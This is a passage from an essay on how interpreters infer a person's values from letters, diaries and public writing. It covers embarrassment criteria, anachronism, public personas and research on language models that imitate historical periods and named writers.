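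Liberals accepted that Jesus would be more conservative than they were on abortion and gay marriage, and conservatives accepted that he would be more liberal than they were on taxing the rich and helping illegal immigrants, so neither group simply attributed its own opinions to him. But the groups disagreed sharply about which kinds of issue were central to their faith. This is a serious problem for anyone inferring values, because an interpreter can report each of a person's opinions fairly and still rank them by the interpreter's own priorities. Relatives who guess what a patient would want can also substitute their own wishes.

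### Checking a portrait

A biographer can guard against some of these mistakes by writing down in advance what would count against her thesis. Someone who suspects that the woman with 3,000 letters was a miser might decide, before opening the next box, that regular gifts to poor relatives would disprove this. When Buchanan visited Chile, he recommended requiring large majorities for government spending, and MacLean acknowledges that Chile's constitution did not include this rule. If she had named the rule beforehand as the mark of his influence, its absence would have counted heavily against her thesis. Instead she credited him with Chile's new electoral system, for which, according to Farrell and Teles, she cited no source that mentions him. This remedy is limited because historians seldom have a thesis until they have read many of the papers.

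Coding the whole collection, with the content-analysis methods that psychologists used on Jenny's letters, would show that the supposed miser wasn't one, because only 60 of the 3,000 letters are mean. A random sample of 200 would do nearly as well, since about four of them would be mean. But even a complete count of the surviving papers can't show that others were burned. For the religious doubter, it would give a precise figure of 9% that was still wrong.

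Machine-learning researchers check for overfitting by testing a model on data they held back while building it. A biographer could do the same by asking an assistant to lock away 300 of the 3,000 letters before she starts. After basing her portrait on the rest, she would write down what she expects to find in the 300, and someone who didn't know her predictions would code them. The miser's biographer would expect dozens of mean letters and find about six. The merchant's second biographer would see his success rate fall from 100% to around 68%.

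If letters about the same quarrel end up in both the pile the biographer reads and the pile she locks away, the test is too easy, so it is better to lock away a whole decade or all the letters to one friend. Heirs who burned letters will have distorted both piles in the same way. The man who doubted would look like a steady believer in each, and a biographer who described him as one would pass the test. To catch that mistake, she needs papers that reached her by another route, such as the 50 letters his friend kept. New discoveries sometimes provide such a test, as Félix Rey's drawings did for accounts of van Gogh's ear. Even then, rival explanations may predict the same evidence, as music and reputation both predicted the donor's public gifts.

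Opponents are good at finding what an author left out. MacLean had three historians criticize every chapter in draft and consulted specialists in several fields, but a libertarian noticed the problem with Koch's speech. Farrell and Teles thought she should also have interviewed people who had known Buchanan, and they report that she said this would have helped his defenders. Those defenders were also the most likely to spot a mistake. They were much less reliable judges of the book as a whole, and one said he looked forward to seeing Duke fire her.

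### Embarrassing evidence

Historians of Jesus use the criterion of embarrassment to deal with biased sources. If a writer reports something awkward for his own side, he probably did not invent it. The standard example is the baptism of Jesus. Meier (1999), in *The Present State of the Third Quest for the Historical Jesus*, notes that the Gospel writers show increasing unease about it, because John the Baptist, supposedly the inferior of the two, gave the sinless Jesus a baptism meant for the forgiveness of sins.

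This reasoning also uses the probability formula. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early Christian writer had a 50% chance of reporting the baptism if it happened and a 2% chance if it didn't. His report then multiplies the odds that it happened by 25.

Rafael Rodríguez wants to abandon the criterion. As Denver Journal's *Jesus, Criteria, and the Demise of Authenticity* summarizes his argument, a story can't have been very embarrassing if the Gospel writers chose to include it. His objection changes both numbers. A truly embarrassed writer would probably have left the story out even if it was true, so the 50% might be 10%. A writer who kept it may have had a use for it that modern readers can't see, so the 2% might be 5%. The report would then only double the odds.

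The objection is a good reason not to rely on a modern reader's sense of what would have embarrassed someone two thousand years ago, since that reader may be projecting. It is weaker in the case of the baptism, where the growing unease that Meier describes suggests that later writers could not avoid a story they would rather not have had. A reply on the religion website Patheos adds that it is odd for critics to reject a historical method for failing to give certainty when they think the search for certainty was a mistake.

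The wider argument about such criteria has lasted at least forty years. Chris Keith, who co-edited a 2012 book against them, writes that its contributors agreed the criteria no longer worked as traditionally used, but disagreed about why and about whether to repair or abandon them. Bible Odyssey's *Criterion of Embarrassment* suggests that the problem may be the task itself, sifting the Gospels for authentic pieces, and describes historians who now study each Gospel as a coherent presentation of Jesus instead. This avoids one kind of selection but brings back Skinner's worry about expecting too much coherence.

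The criterion is also limited as a guide to values, because it helps to establish what happened but not how much it mattered to the person. The letters that Woolson marked "burn" are probably candid about her brother, but a biographer who trusted only those letters would have little idea what else she cared about.

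## Anachronism in reading a person's values

Anachronism means attributing to one time something that belongs to another. Even an interpreter who keeps her own values out of a record can do this by giving old words their present meanings, by crediting people with positions on questions they never faced, or by treating what someone valued at one age as what they valued at another.

### Old words with new meanings

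In "Of Enthusiasm," a chapter added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1700, John Locke argued against enthusiasm, which in his day usually meant believing, without good evidence, that God had spoken to you privately. The chapter shows that Locke valued having reasons for a belief. A reader who takes the word in its present sense will think that he distrusted eager people, though the chapter offers little evidence of how he felt about eagerness.

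Asard, in *Quentin Skinner and His Critics*, notes that Skinner criticized historians who study a text in isolation because they overlook such changes in meaning. The change in "enthusiasm" is fairly easy to catch, because the chapter soon stops making sense if the word is read in its modern sense, but smaller differences are easier to miss. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares an 1888 medical textbook, which calls the beat of the heart's ventricles the "real cause" of blood flow, with a modern language model's answer, which calls the heartbeat its "primary driver". All the words in the modern answer existed in 1888, but "real cause" implies that there is only one cause, and "primary driver" does not. If a Victorian wrote that drink was the real cause of poverty, a biographer who paraphrased him as calling it a major factor would make him seem more moderate than he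 was. Skinner advised studying how people used a word, which means reading the writer's contemporaries as well as the writer.

### Questions that nobody had asked yet

Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century political writer, remarked on the executive role of a ruler and the legislative role of the people. Modern commentators have debated whether he had a doctrine of the separation of powers, a debate Skinner called meaningless. The modern doctrine holds that political freedom depends on keeping the two powers apart, and it comes from a theory about the fall of the Roman Republic first proposed about two centuries after Marsilius died. Marsilius took his remarks from Aristotle and was not discussing freedom. It would be wrong to say either that he valued the separation of powers or that he was indifferent to it.

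Skinner used the word "prolepsis" for a related mistake, in which a historian describes an act by its later significance and then assumes the person intended that significance. According to Asard, Skinner accepts calling Locke a founder of liberalism, but not claiming that Locke intended to found it.

The poet Petrarch's letter about climbing Mont Ventoux, in Provence, is a good example of a text that has been read anachronistically. In the letter, dated 26 April 1336, Petrarch says his only motive was to see what so great a height had to offer. Barksdale (2025) writes in *How a Renaissance Poet's 1336 Climb Inspired Generations of Hikers* that few people paid the letter much attention until the mid-1800s, when historians began to treat the Renaissance as a single era. One of them, Georg Voigt, suggested that Petrarch became the first modern man on that summit. Mountaineers were founding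 alpine clubs at about the same time, and were pleased to find a predecessor. Ellis, in *Dissent from Mt. Ventoux*, describes the letter as almost a talisman for summoning the secular spirit of the Renaissance.

The rest of the letter is much less secular. On the summit Petrarch opened his copy of Augustine's *Confessions* and read a rebuke to men who marvel at mountains and neglect themselves. He went down in silence, and he ended the letter by urging people to trample on their appetites instead of standing on mountain-tops. The first page alone suggests that he valued exploration for its own sake, but the whole letter suggests that he cared more about his soul. Nineteenth-century readers quoted only the part that sounded like them.

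Petrarch's letter can also mislead a biographer about when he held these values. He presents it as written within hours of the climb, when he was 31. Modern scholars think he more likely wrote it in the 1350s, while assembling his collected letters and after its addressee had died. Some doubt that he made the climb at all. If the later date is right, the letter is mainly evidence of his values at around fifty. A biographer who used it to describe the young Petrarch would repeat the mistake of the historians who called the young Locke a liberal.

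### Describing values and judging them

Skinner complained that historians praised or blamed past writers according to how far they "aspired to the condition of being ourselves". He also argued that nobody can fail at something they never tried. In *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism*, Lamb recalls that one of Skinner's targets was the charge that Rousseau bears special responsibility for totalitarian government.

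None of this rules out moral judgement. Suppose a planter's letters of 1780 are full of concern for his daughters' schooling and show none for the people he enslaved. An interpreter can report that ranking accurately and also say that it was wicked. She would be wrong to infer from the cruelty of slavery that he enjoyed cruelty, or from his kindness as a father that he privately disapproved of slavery. Either claim needs evidence from his own life. His silence is still some evidence of his values, because Quakers and others were already condemning slavery by 1780, so the question was available to him in a way it was not to Marsilius.

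Some scholars defend reading the past with present concerns in mind. Armitage's *In Defense of Presentism* complains that historians seem allergic to moral questions. Frazer's *The Ethics of Interpretation in Political Theory and Intellectual History* argues that historical and "presentist" readers are doing different things, and that they disagree about which is worth doing rather than about method. Frazer's argument is fair to someone who reads Locke for ideas about government today, but it doesn't help an interpreter who wants to know what Locke valued, since she has already chosen the historical question.

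### When a later category helps

Lamb thinks Skinner was too strict, because readers can fairly bring later questions to an argument that its author deliberately made at an abstract level. Lamb's examples include David Hume on the problem of induction and the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's use of Locke in current debates about equality.

Later categories can also explain things that nobody understood at the time. In the early twentieth century many people blamed the disease beriberi on a fungus, when the cause was a poor diet. A historian can correctly say that a sailor fell ill in 1905 for lack of a vitamin, since the cause of his illness didn't depend on what he knew. But the historian can't say he was careless about his vitamins, because he didn't know about them. Skinner's rule that nobody can be described as doing something if they could not have understood the description is right about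 values and intentions, but too strict for causes.

A reasonable test is whether the person could have understood a description of his values if someone had explained it using only ideas he already had. Hume passes easily because he asked why past experience should be any guide to the future, whatever later philosophers called the problem. A drinker in 1800 would have recognised hyperbolic discounting if someone had explained it as wanting a thing more because it is close at hand. Marsilius fails because the explanation would have to begin with a theory of Roman history and a worry about liberty that he didn't share. A person doesn't have to agree with the description to pass. The planter would have understood the charge that he valued profit above other people's lives, though he would probably have denied it.

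### Would Mill have banned cigarettes?

People often ask what a dead person would have thought about something new. To answer, an interpreter has to decide which of the person's beliefs to update and which of his values to hold fixed, and the record doesn't determine either choice.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may not stop an adult from doing something merely because it harms him. Mill opposed prohibiting alcohol and banning the import of opium into China. But he thought nobody should be free to sell himself into slavery, because anyone who did so would be using his freedom to give it up. Would Mill have supported a ban on selling cigarettes to adults?

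Two interpreters can disagree about whether Mill would support a smoking ban, even if both use true facts and hold his love of liberty fixed. The first imagines telling him that smoking causes lung cancer, and concludes that he would still oppose a ban because the main victim is the smoker. The second also tells him that nicotine is addictive, that many smokers started in their teens, and that many want to stop and can't. She concludes that he might support a ban, because such a habit resembles a contract to sell oneself into slavery, which Mill thought should not be enforced.

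The record better supports the case against a ban, since Mill knew about drunkards and opium users and still opposed prohibition. But he held that view with an 1859 understanding of addiction, which the second interpreter wants to replace.

The interpreter also has no natural place to stop updating Mill's beliefs. He can't understand the question without learning something new, but if he gets a modern education, friends and childhood, his answer will probably be whatever philosophers of his type think now. David Lewis wanted the interpreter to imagine having lived the other person's life, whereas here she imagines Mill having lived part of hers. She can at least list the beliefs she changed, so that readers can see how much of the answer came from her.

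### Language models that speak for the past

Some researchers hope to question language models in place of dead people. Most models learn from modern text, so Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested whether instructions could prevent anachronisms. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. A second model, which they had trained to guess publication dates, dated most of the results to the twenty-first century. On a scale where 0 means that the guessed dates for GPT-4o's text exactly match those for the real books, GPT-4o scored 0.31 with one example passage and 0.35 with twenty.

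Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, worked much better. A smaller OpenAI model fine-tuned on about two thousand examples from the period scored 0.002. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006, though its prose made less sense.

Human readers were harder to fool. Underwood and colleagues chose 250 passages on subjects that people now see differently, including beriberi, Alsace (then part of Germany) and sunrise on the moon. Experts who saw one real passage beside three imitations picked the real one 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's version 30% of the time. In an earlier trial, experts judged passages one at a time and found the task very hard, partly because they had to decide how ethnocentric a plausible answer from 1914 would be. The researchers tentatively concluded that a reliable simulation might require a model trained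 on period text from the start.

The Chronologic benchmark, from September 2026, partly overturns that conclusion. It has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, letters, trial records and novels. Each question describes the kind of writer who should be answering, and the correct answer is something a writer of the period wrote. One question is about how much credit Baman Das Basu, a nationalist historian writing in 1922, gave the British politician Thomas Macaulay for Western education in India. Basu stressed the part Indians had played, and pointed out that they had a college long before Macaulay wrote his minute on education. One wrong answer comes from an 1882 colonial government report that credited Macaulay. A model that offered a general "period view" would fail to distinguish Basu's view from the report's.

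For 520 of the questions, a judge, itself a language model, checks whether an answer is at least as good as the real one. For the other 346, the judge compares the answer with several right and wrong ones in pairs, and a Bradley-Terry model, the kind developers use to learn from human comparisons, helps turn the results into a score. Underwood and colleagues set the scale so that authentic answers average 90. Separate models score the style. These are some of the results when models wrote freely:

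| Model | Content of written passages | Fit with the target date | Sounds human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 26.0 | 19.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | 53.8 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
| Talkie-1930, trained only on pre-1931 text | 32.9 | 87.7 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 99.3 | 23.7 |

GPT-6 Astra imitates the style of a given year almost perfectly and scores 96 on questions of knowledge and inference, but its passages still fall well short of authentic ones. Underwood and colleagues found that recent models caricature the past. They put "thee" and "thou" into dialogue where nobody would have said them, and can make female characters exaggeratedly pious. This is a serious fault for inferring values because it distorts exactly the attitudes that differ from today's. The models do use the description of the writer, however, since GPT-5.4's score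 for written passages fell from 68 to 54 when the researchers gave it the wrong descriptions.

The benchmark draws mostly on published writing, so it reflects educated people more than others. It also tests types of writer instead of named individuals, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could work out what Mill would say about cigarettes.

Researchers have also built larger models from period text alone. Talkie-1930 has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, reports that it was trained on 260 billion tokens (fragments of words) published before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens and wrote a test of 2,344 events, partly to check that the model had no information from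 after 1913. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model with a knowledge cutoff.

On Chronologic, Talkie-1930 was better than the other open models tested at assigning high probability to authentic answers, but much worse than the newest commercial models at writing its own. Wilkens also notes that Talkie shows how hard it is to keep later knowledge out of a model. Even a model without any later knowledge would not have a single point of view. Talkie's training text runs from 1831 to 1930, and the model tends to write as if the date were later than the one requested. Someone would also have to explain the modern evidence on nicotine to such a model before it could answer the question about Mill, and would have to choose what to tell it.

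A model can also voice a historical belief without reasoning from it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.3 play ten historical figures and five typical characters from their eras. For each one, they wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed and 120 false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. Charles Darwin, for example, would have believed that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". They then used a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and scores statements so that the model's typical false statement gets 0 and its typical true one gets 1.

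Fine-tuning the model to play a character raised the probe score of the false statements that character believed by only 0.05. When the researchers had the model assert one of these statements and then replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", it stood by the statement 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that people of the period also believed. When a later question depended on the false belief, the model reasoned from it in about 35% of cases. A deeper training method, which used a written account of the character's outlook and self-descriptions in the character's voice, raised the probe score by 0.12 and the rate at which the model stood by the false statements to 62%.

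A model that stands firm when challenged is not necessarily portraying Darwin accurately, since the real Darwin might have backed down about the aether if enough physicists had disagreed with him. Sturgeon and colleagues also accept that the probe may be tracking how likely a statement sounds, and its scores predicted the model's behaviour only weakly. The statements also concerned facts, not values. But the 35% is still a problem for anyone who wants to extend a dead person's values, because a model that talks like Darwin and reasons from modern physics will mix the two, and its style won't show which parts are which.

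### The patient who stopped posting

Anachronism can happen within a single life. In *Keeping the humans in the loop*, Cordeiro and Kirjanenko invented a patient, Stephan, whose infected foot has left him too confused to decide whether doctors should amputate it. His doctor is considering an AI system that would predict his choice from his emails and online posts. Seventeen years ago, soon after learning that he had diabetes, Stephan wrote that he would rather be dead than blind or immobile. Five years ago he stopped communicating online and began to confide in his support worker, who told him about advances in prosthetics. Two years ago the birth of his first grandchild gave him a new sense of purpose.

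Even without this history, the old posts would be weak evidence. Suppose a person has, say, a 5% chance each year of changing his mind about something like this. The chance that he hasn't changed it in seventeen years is 0.95¹⁷, or about 42%. Events like the birth of a grandchild make a change more likely.

Stephan's beliefs and his values may both have changed. If he now thinks he could walk on a prosthetic leg, he can accept an amputation and still hate the idea of being immobile. If he now wants to watch Anya grow up, he may accept being immobile as well. No reader could find this second change in the posts, because they stop three years before she was born. Emily may know about it, though she could also be wrong or could have influenced the views she reports. Cordeiro and Kirjanenko argue that human decision-makers remain necessary alongside such systems, but they invented the case to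 make that point, so it can't show how often real patients change in this way.

A biographer of Stephan could record both his earlier and later values and date each, but his doctor has to act, and so has to decide which values to follow. Stephan is now too ill to think clearly. He left no written record of his last clear-headed view, so a rule favouring that view, though it sounds sensible, would be hard to apply. With wills, courts avoid much of this difficulty by looking to what the testator intended on the date of the will, and a testator who changes her mind can make a new one.

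Even complete evidence might not settle which values to attribute to a person whose values changed. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, because he knows that his ideals may fade and regards them as essential to who he is. In middle age he asks her to consent. She knows what he valued at both ages, and more of his letters from either period would not help her decide which values to follow.

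## Mistaking the public persona for the person

People present different values to different readers. The same person might write a newspaper column, a letter to a bank and a note to a lover in one afternoon. Each depends on what the writer cares about, but also on who will read it and what the writer stands to gain or lose. A public persona is the self that a person presents to an audience. An interpreter who has only public documents can easily mistake the persona's values for the person's own.

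Suppose a columnist's readers love to hear thrift praised. Half the writers in his position are thrifty at home and half are spendthrifts, but both kinds praise thrift in 95% of their columns. A biographer who has read 500 of his columns can predict whether the next one will praise thrift and be right about 95% of the time, and she will do about as well on 50 columns she set aside as a test. But she still can't tell whether he is thrifty, because either kind of writer would have written the same columns. Her guess about whether he pays his debts would be no better than chance, and one bank statement would improve it more than another 500 columns.

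### Performances and pressures

*The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1956), by the sociologist Erving Goffman, compares everyday behaviour to acting. Goffman distinguished the impressions people give, mostly in words, from those they give off through conduct they seem not to control. In an example from Shetland, where he did fieldwork, a crofter's wife serves local food to a visitor from the mainland. She listens politely while he says how much he likes it, but also watches how fast he lifts his spoon. Letters can contain similar signs, such as a crossing-out or a subject the writer keeps returning to. Goffman warned that people who know others are watching for these signs can fake them.

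He also described "back regions", such as a hotel kitchen, where the staff drop the manner they use with guests. But waiters in the kitchen still have an audience, and may exaggerate their contempt for the guests to amuse the cooks.

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. On his account, people deciding what to say in public weigh their influence on the outcome, other people's reactions, and the satisfaction of speaking their minds. One person in a large country has almost no influence, so the decision usually depends on the other two. Suppose a citizen would gain 4 points of satisfaction from criticising the government and lose 10 through her neighbours' disapproval. She keeps quiet. If enough neighbours start criticising the government that the loss falls to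 3, she speaks out, although her values haven't changed.

Kuran used this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. After the communist governments fell, the pressure reversed, and people who had supported them had a reason to deny it. A biographer of an East German official therefore can't assume that his 1991 memoir reflects his values more accurately than his 1985 speeches.

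### Reading between the lines

The political philosopher Leo Strauss thought a careful reader could sometimes recover a writer's hidden opinion from the public text. In *Persecution and the Art of Writing*, a 1941 essay that he later expanded into a book, he argued that writers with forbidden opinions may put the approved view on the surface and leave hints of their own view for attentive readers, a practice scholars call esoteric writing. Strauss imagined a historian in a totalitarian state who publishes an attack on liberalism. Most of it is dull, but the historian has to explain the liberal view before refuting it, and there he writes three or four sentences lively enough to catch the attention of thoughtful young readers. Strauss also told interpreters to look for contradictions and strange repetitions, and to suspect that a skilled writer's elementary blunders are deliberate.

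Some writers certainly worked this way. Denis Diderot explained in the *Encyclopédie*, the French reference work he edited, that its cross-references could quietly undermine opinions nobody dared to insult openly. The article on cannibals, for example, refers readers to the Eucharist and communion.

Strauss's method can support almost any reading, because it lets an interpreter take a weak defence of religion as a hint that the philosopher doesn't believe in it, and a strong defence as skilful concealment. Quentin Skinner objected that Strauss could also dismiss anyone who missed the hidden message as a careless reader, which makes the interpretation very hard to criticise. Contradictions are weak evidence of secret dissent, because sincere writers contradict themselves too. If 80% of secret dissenters and 70% of sincere believers contradict themselves in a long book, finding a contradiction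 multiplies the odds of dissent by only about 1.14.

Strauss prohibited reading between the lines wherever it would be less exact than not doing so, and he wanted interpreters to start from what an author explicitly wrote. These rules are sensible, but they leave the interpreter to judge the exactness of a theory she likes. Evidence from outside the suspicious passage is a better check. Diderot, for example, described his own technique, and another writer might admit his caution in a letter to a friend abroad. Without such evidence, an interpreter can say only that the author may have held a secret opinion.

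### Philip Larkin's letters

Private papers can change a reputation quickly. When the poet Philip Larkin died in December 1985, many British readers thought of him as a gloomy, funny, rather lovable librarian from Hull. Anthony Thwaite's selection of his letters came out in 1992 and Andrew Motion's biography a year later. Both contained Larkin's racist jokes, evidence of his contempt for women and a good deal about pornography. The poet Tom Paulin called what the letters revealed "the sewer under the national monument Larkin became".

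Larkin's papers survived partly by accident. In his will, he told his trustees to destroy his unpublished writing unread, but he also gave them power to publish it. A barrister advised that the clauses contradicted each other, and the trustees kept the papers. His secretary, Betty Mackereth, shredded his diaries at his request.

Paulin's view assumes that the letters show the real Larkin and the poems a respectable surface. This view has some merit, because Larkin had no public to please when he wrote to a friend, and he wrote things that would have damaged his reputation if published. By Kuran's reasoning, people are more candid when candour is less likely to hurt them.

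But Larkin's friends were an audience too. Many of the worst passages are in letters to a few men who enjoyed that sort of joke, including the novelist Kingsley Amis and an old schoolfriend, Colin Gunner. He wrote gently to his mother for decades about socks and the weather, and decorated the pages with drawings. James Booth, a former colleague who published a biography in 2014, argued that Larkin was playing parts for particular correspondents. Larkin also revered black jazz musicians, and wrote a love poem of sorts to Sidney Bechet.

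Diaries have the same problem. Leo Tolstoy's wife and his chief disciple both read his diary and fought over who should keep it. In the last summer of his life he started another one, "for myself alone", and hid it in his boot, but his wife found it. His ordinary diary for 1910 shouldn't be read as Tolstoy talking to himself, because it had at least two other readers.

Private writing is often more candid about what the public would punish, but it can be less candid about what a friend would find soft or dull. Booth's defence explains why Larkin exaggerated to Amis more than to his mother. Still, a man who cared much about racial equality would hardly have kept making racist jokes for years, for any audience. The letters are good evidence that he didn't care much about it, but poor evidence that contempt mattered more to him than the jazz or the poems.

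### What survivors praise

Other people can also create a persona for someone who has died. *An exploration of basic human values in 38 million obituaries* (Markowitz, Mazzuchi and colleagues, 2025) analysed American death notices from 1998 to 2024, using a dictionary of 1,068 words covering ten values. The most common values were tradition, found in 80% of obituaries, benevolence (care for people close to one) in 76%, and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) in 36%. Achievement and power each appeared in less than a quarter.

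The average obituary has about 175 words, and relatives usually write it for other mourners. Few families would print that a man loved power, even if he did. Obituaries therefore don't establish that four-fifths of dead Americans valued tradition. The counting method adds another distortion. "Wife" and "mother" count as words of benevolence, so a notice can score for that value just by stating a woman's family relationships. Men scored higher than women for conformity. The researchers suggest this is largely because the dictionary includes words such as "served", which appear in accounts of military careers.

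The pandemic gives the clearest sign that obituaries don't track the values of the dead. Over its first three months, benevolent language in obituaries fell by 0.37 standard deviations compared with the two months before, and over four years it was still down by 0.20. Americans can't have become less caring that fast, and Markowitz and colleagues cite evidence that benevolent behaviour increased. They suggest that isolation made it harder for relatives to describe the caring things people did. The virus also killed mostly older people, whose obituaries mention benevolence less, and this may have contributed to the fall.

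A kind phrase in an obituary is therefore very weak evidence that a particular person was kind. If 78% of kind people and 70% of unkind people get one, it multiplies the odds of kindness by about 1.1. An unusual detail, such as forty years of rescuing greyhounds, is stronger evidence because the family probably didn't get the idea from other obituaries.

### Imitating a named writer

Researchers have also built language models of particular people from their published work. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between systems imitating a person's form (appearance and style) and content (what the person might say or do). Most tests have focused on style and on what the person might say.

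An early example is *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), which used GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is primitive by today's standards. The researchers trained it further on the works of Daniel Dennett, who wrote about consciousness and free will. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, then asked the model the same questions and kept its first four answers to each, without picking the best. Then 425 people tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

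Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked out his answers from machine-generated ones 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. Readers of a philosophy blog did about as well as the experts, while ordinary participants did only slightly better than chance. On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the machine-generated answers more often than Dennett's.

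"Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher" shows that a model could produce paragraphs that specialists took for Dennett's. It is much weaker evidence of his values, because none of the questions required him to give anything up. Dennett loved sailing and sculpture as well as philosophy, and even a perfect imitation of his prose might not show how he divided a free summer among them.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Profile*, built CharacterBot to learn the worldview as well as the style of the Chinese writer Lu Xun, who died in 1936. They trained it on 638 essays from 17 collections. GPT-4o wrote three multiple-choice questions about each essay, addressed to Lu Xun as "you". On questions held back for testing, CharacterBot scored 88%, the model it was built from scored 79%, and GPT-4o scored 73%.

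The held-back questions came from essays CharacterBot was trained on, so the test is closer to a reading-comprehension exam than to predicting what Lu Xun would think about something new. The gains were also largest for style. When the models rewrote plain sentences in his style, an automatic judge accepted 94% of CharacterBot's versions and 47% of GPT-4o's. On open questions, the same judge gave both models 3.2 out of 5 for content, although two human raters gave CharacterBot 3.8 and GPT-4o 3.5.

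One step in the training ignores the difference between persona and person. The researchers had the essays rewritten in the third person, with phrases such as "Lu Xun believed" added throughout. But Lu Xun was a satirist who published under dozens of pen names to get past the censors, and what he published was not always a plain statement of belief. The scoring could also be too literal. In one example, a rival model tentatively linked "Lu Sao", a name in the question, to Rousseau, and Wang and colleagues counted this as an error, although Lu Sao was a common Chinese spelling of Rousseau at the time.

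Lu Xun attacked the traditional Chinese family in his essays, and a reader of them would expect him to refuse an arranged marriage, or at least to end one. In 1906 he had accepted a bride his mother chose, Zhu An. He wrote the essays later, so he may have changed his mind in between. But he never divorced her, and he supported her for the rest of his life, even while he lived with another woman, Xu Guangping. Duty to his mother and pity for Zhu An may both have mattered more to him than the essays suggest. A fairer test of CharacterBot would be to have it predict his private letters, preferably the originals, because he revised his correspondence with Xu before publishing it.

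### Words for Christopher Pelkey

In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey after a confrontation at a red light in Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of Pelkey said he forgave Horcasitas and that in another life they could probably have been friends.

Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the words for the AI video of him. CBS News reported that she had struggled for years with her own statement, but wrote easily once she thought about what her brother would say. She may well have been right about him. She knew him far better than any biographer could, and she wasn't simply attributing the family's feelings to him, since relatives expressed anger at the same hearing (Pereira, 2025, *Murder victim 'speaks' beyond the grave in AI generated video at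 sentencing*). But she had to infer whether he would forgive his killer, because nobody had seen him make that decision.

The judge, Todd Lang, said the video felt genuine and that the forgiveness in it "reflects the character I heard about today", according to ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*. Presumably he had heard about that character from people who loved Pelkey. One of them had written the script, so the video could not confirm what they told him, and he risked counting the same evidence twice.

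Lang gave Horcasitas ten and a half years, a year more than prosecutors had requested. *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that the state and the victims argued on appeal that the video was clearly credited to Wales and no different from others that families show. The Arizona Court of Appeals disagreed and on 30 September 2026 ordered a new sentencing. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, explains that the court had no objection to the genuine footage of Pelkey. The court found the synthetic part unreliable because it presented his sister's imagined statements as his own, and held that telling the judge the video was artificial did not fix the problem.

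The distinction matters outside court too. When a convincing likeness of Pelkey says "I forgive you", the listener can easily forget that the words are someone else's interpretation of him. If Wales had instead said "my brother would have forgiven you", a listener could have asked how she knew.

### Getting past the audience

Interpreters have several ways to separate a person's values from what they show an audience, and each works only under certain conditions. Acting anonymously removes most of the reward for looking good, which is why an anonymous gift helped to distinguish the donor who loved music from one who wanted a reputation. Chuck Feeney, who made a fortune from duty-free shops, secretly transferred most of it to a charitable foundation in 1984. The foundation concealed the source of its grants until 1997, when the sale of the business was about to expose him. Thirteen years of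 secrecy suggests that he didn't mainly want applause. But anonymous givers whose secret came out are overrepresented in the record, and even a secret giver may want to admire himself.

A sacrifice is convincing evidence of someone's values only if they lose more by it than they gain from their audience. A politician who resigns in protest against a war may lose a salary and gain a following. Her resignation is much better evidence that she opposes the war if her voters support it.

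Comparing audiences helps most when they want to hear different things. Suppose 90% of politicians who believe in free trade would praise it to exporters, and so would 80% of those who don't. To farmers who fear imports, 60% of the believers would praise it and 5% of the others. Praising free trade to the exporters multiplies the odds that a politician believes in it by about 1.1, and praising it to the farmers multiplies them by 12. An interpreter should therefore look first for the readers a writer had least reason to please. Letters to ten like-minded friends add little more evidence than letters to one of them.

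Courts give special weight to statements against interest. American federal rules, for instance, allow some second-hand evidence of a statement if it could cause the speaker so much trouble that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true. An interpreter who relies on such statements has to check when the person made them. In 1764, Voltaire revealed in an anonymous pamphlet that Jean-Jacques Rousseau, famous for a book on education, had abandoned his children. Rousseau later admitted in his *Confessions* that he had left them at a foundling hospital. The admission looks like painful honesty, but by then denial would have hurt him more than confession, and confession suited his persona as the one man who hid nothing.

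### When the persona is sincere

It is sometimes a mistake to treat the persona as something to get past, as all these remedies do. People choose their personas, within limits, and may choose one because it represents what they want to be. Larkin worked on some of his poems for months, but he dashed off his letters to Amis to make him laugh. Those poems are at least as good a guide to his values as the letters.

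A person can sincerely hold a value and still fail to live up to it, as may be true of a drinker who resolves every morning to stop. If a man preaches patience but shouts at his children, it is some evidence that he does value patience if he later apologises to them in private.

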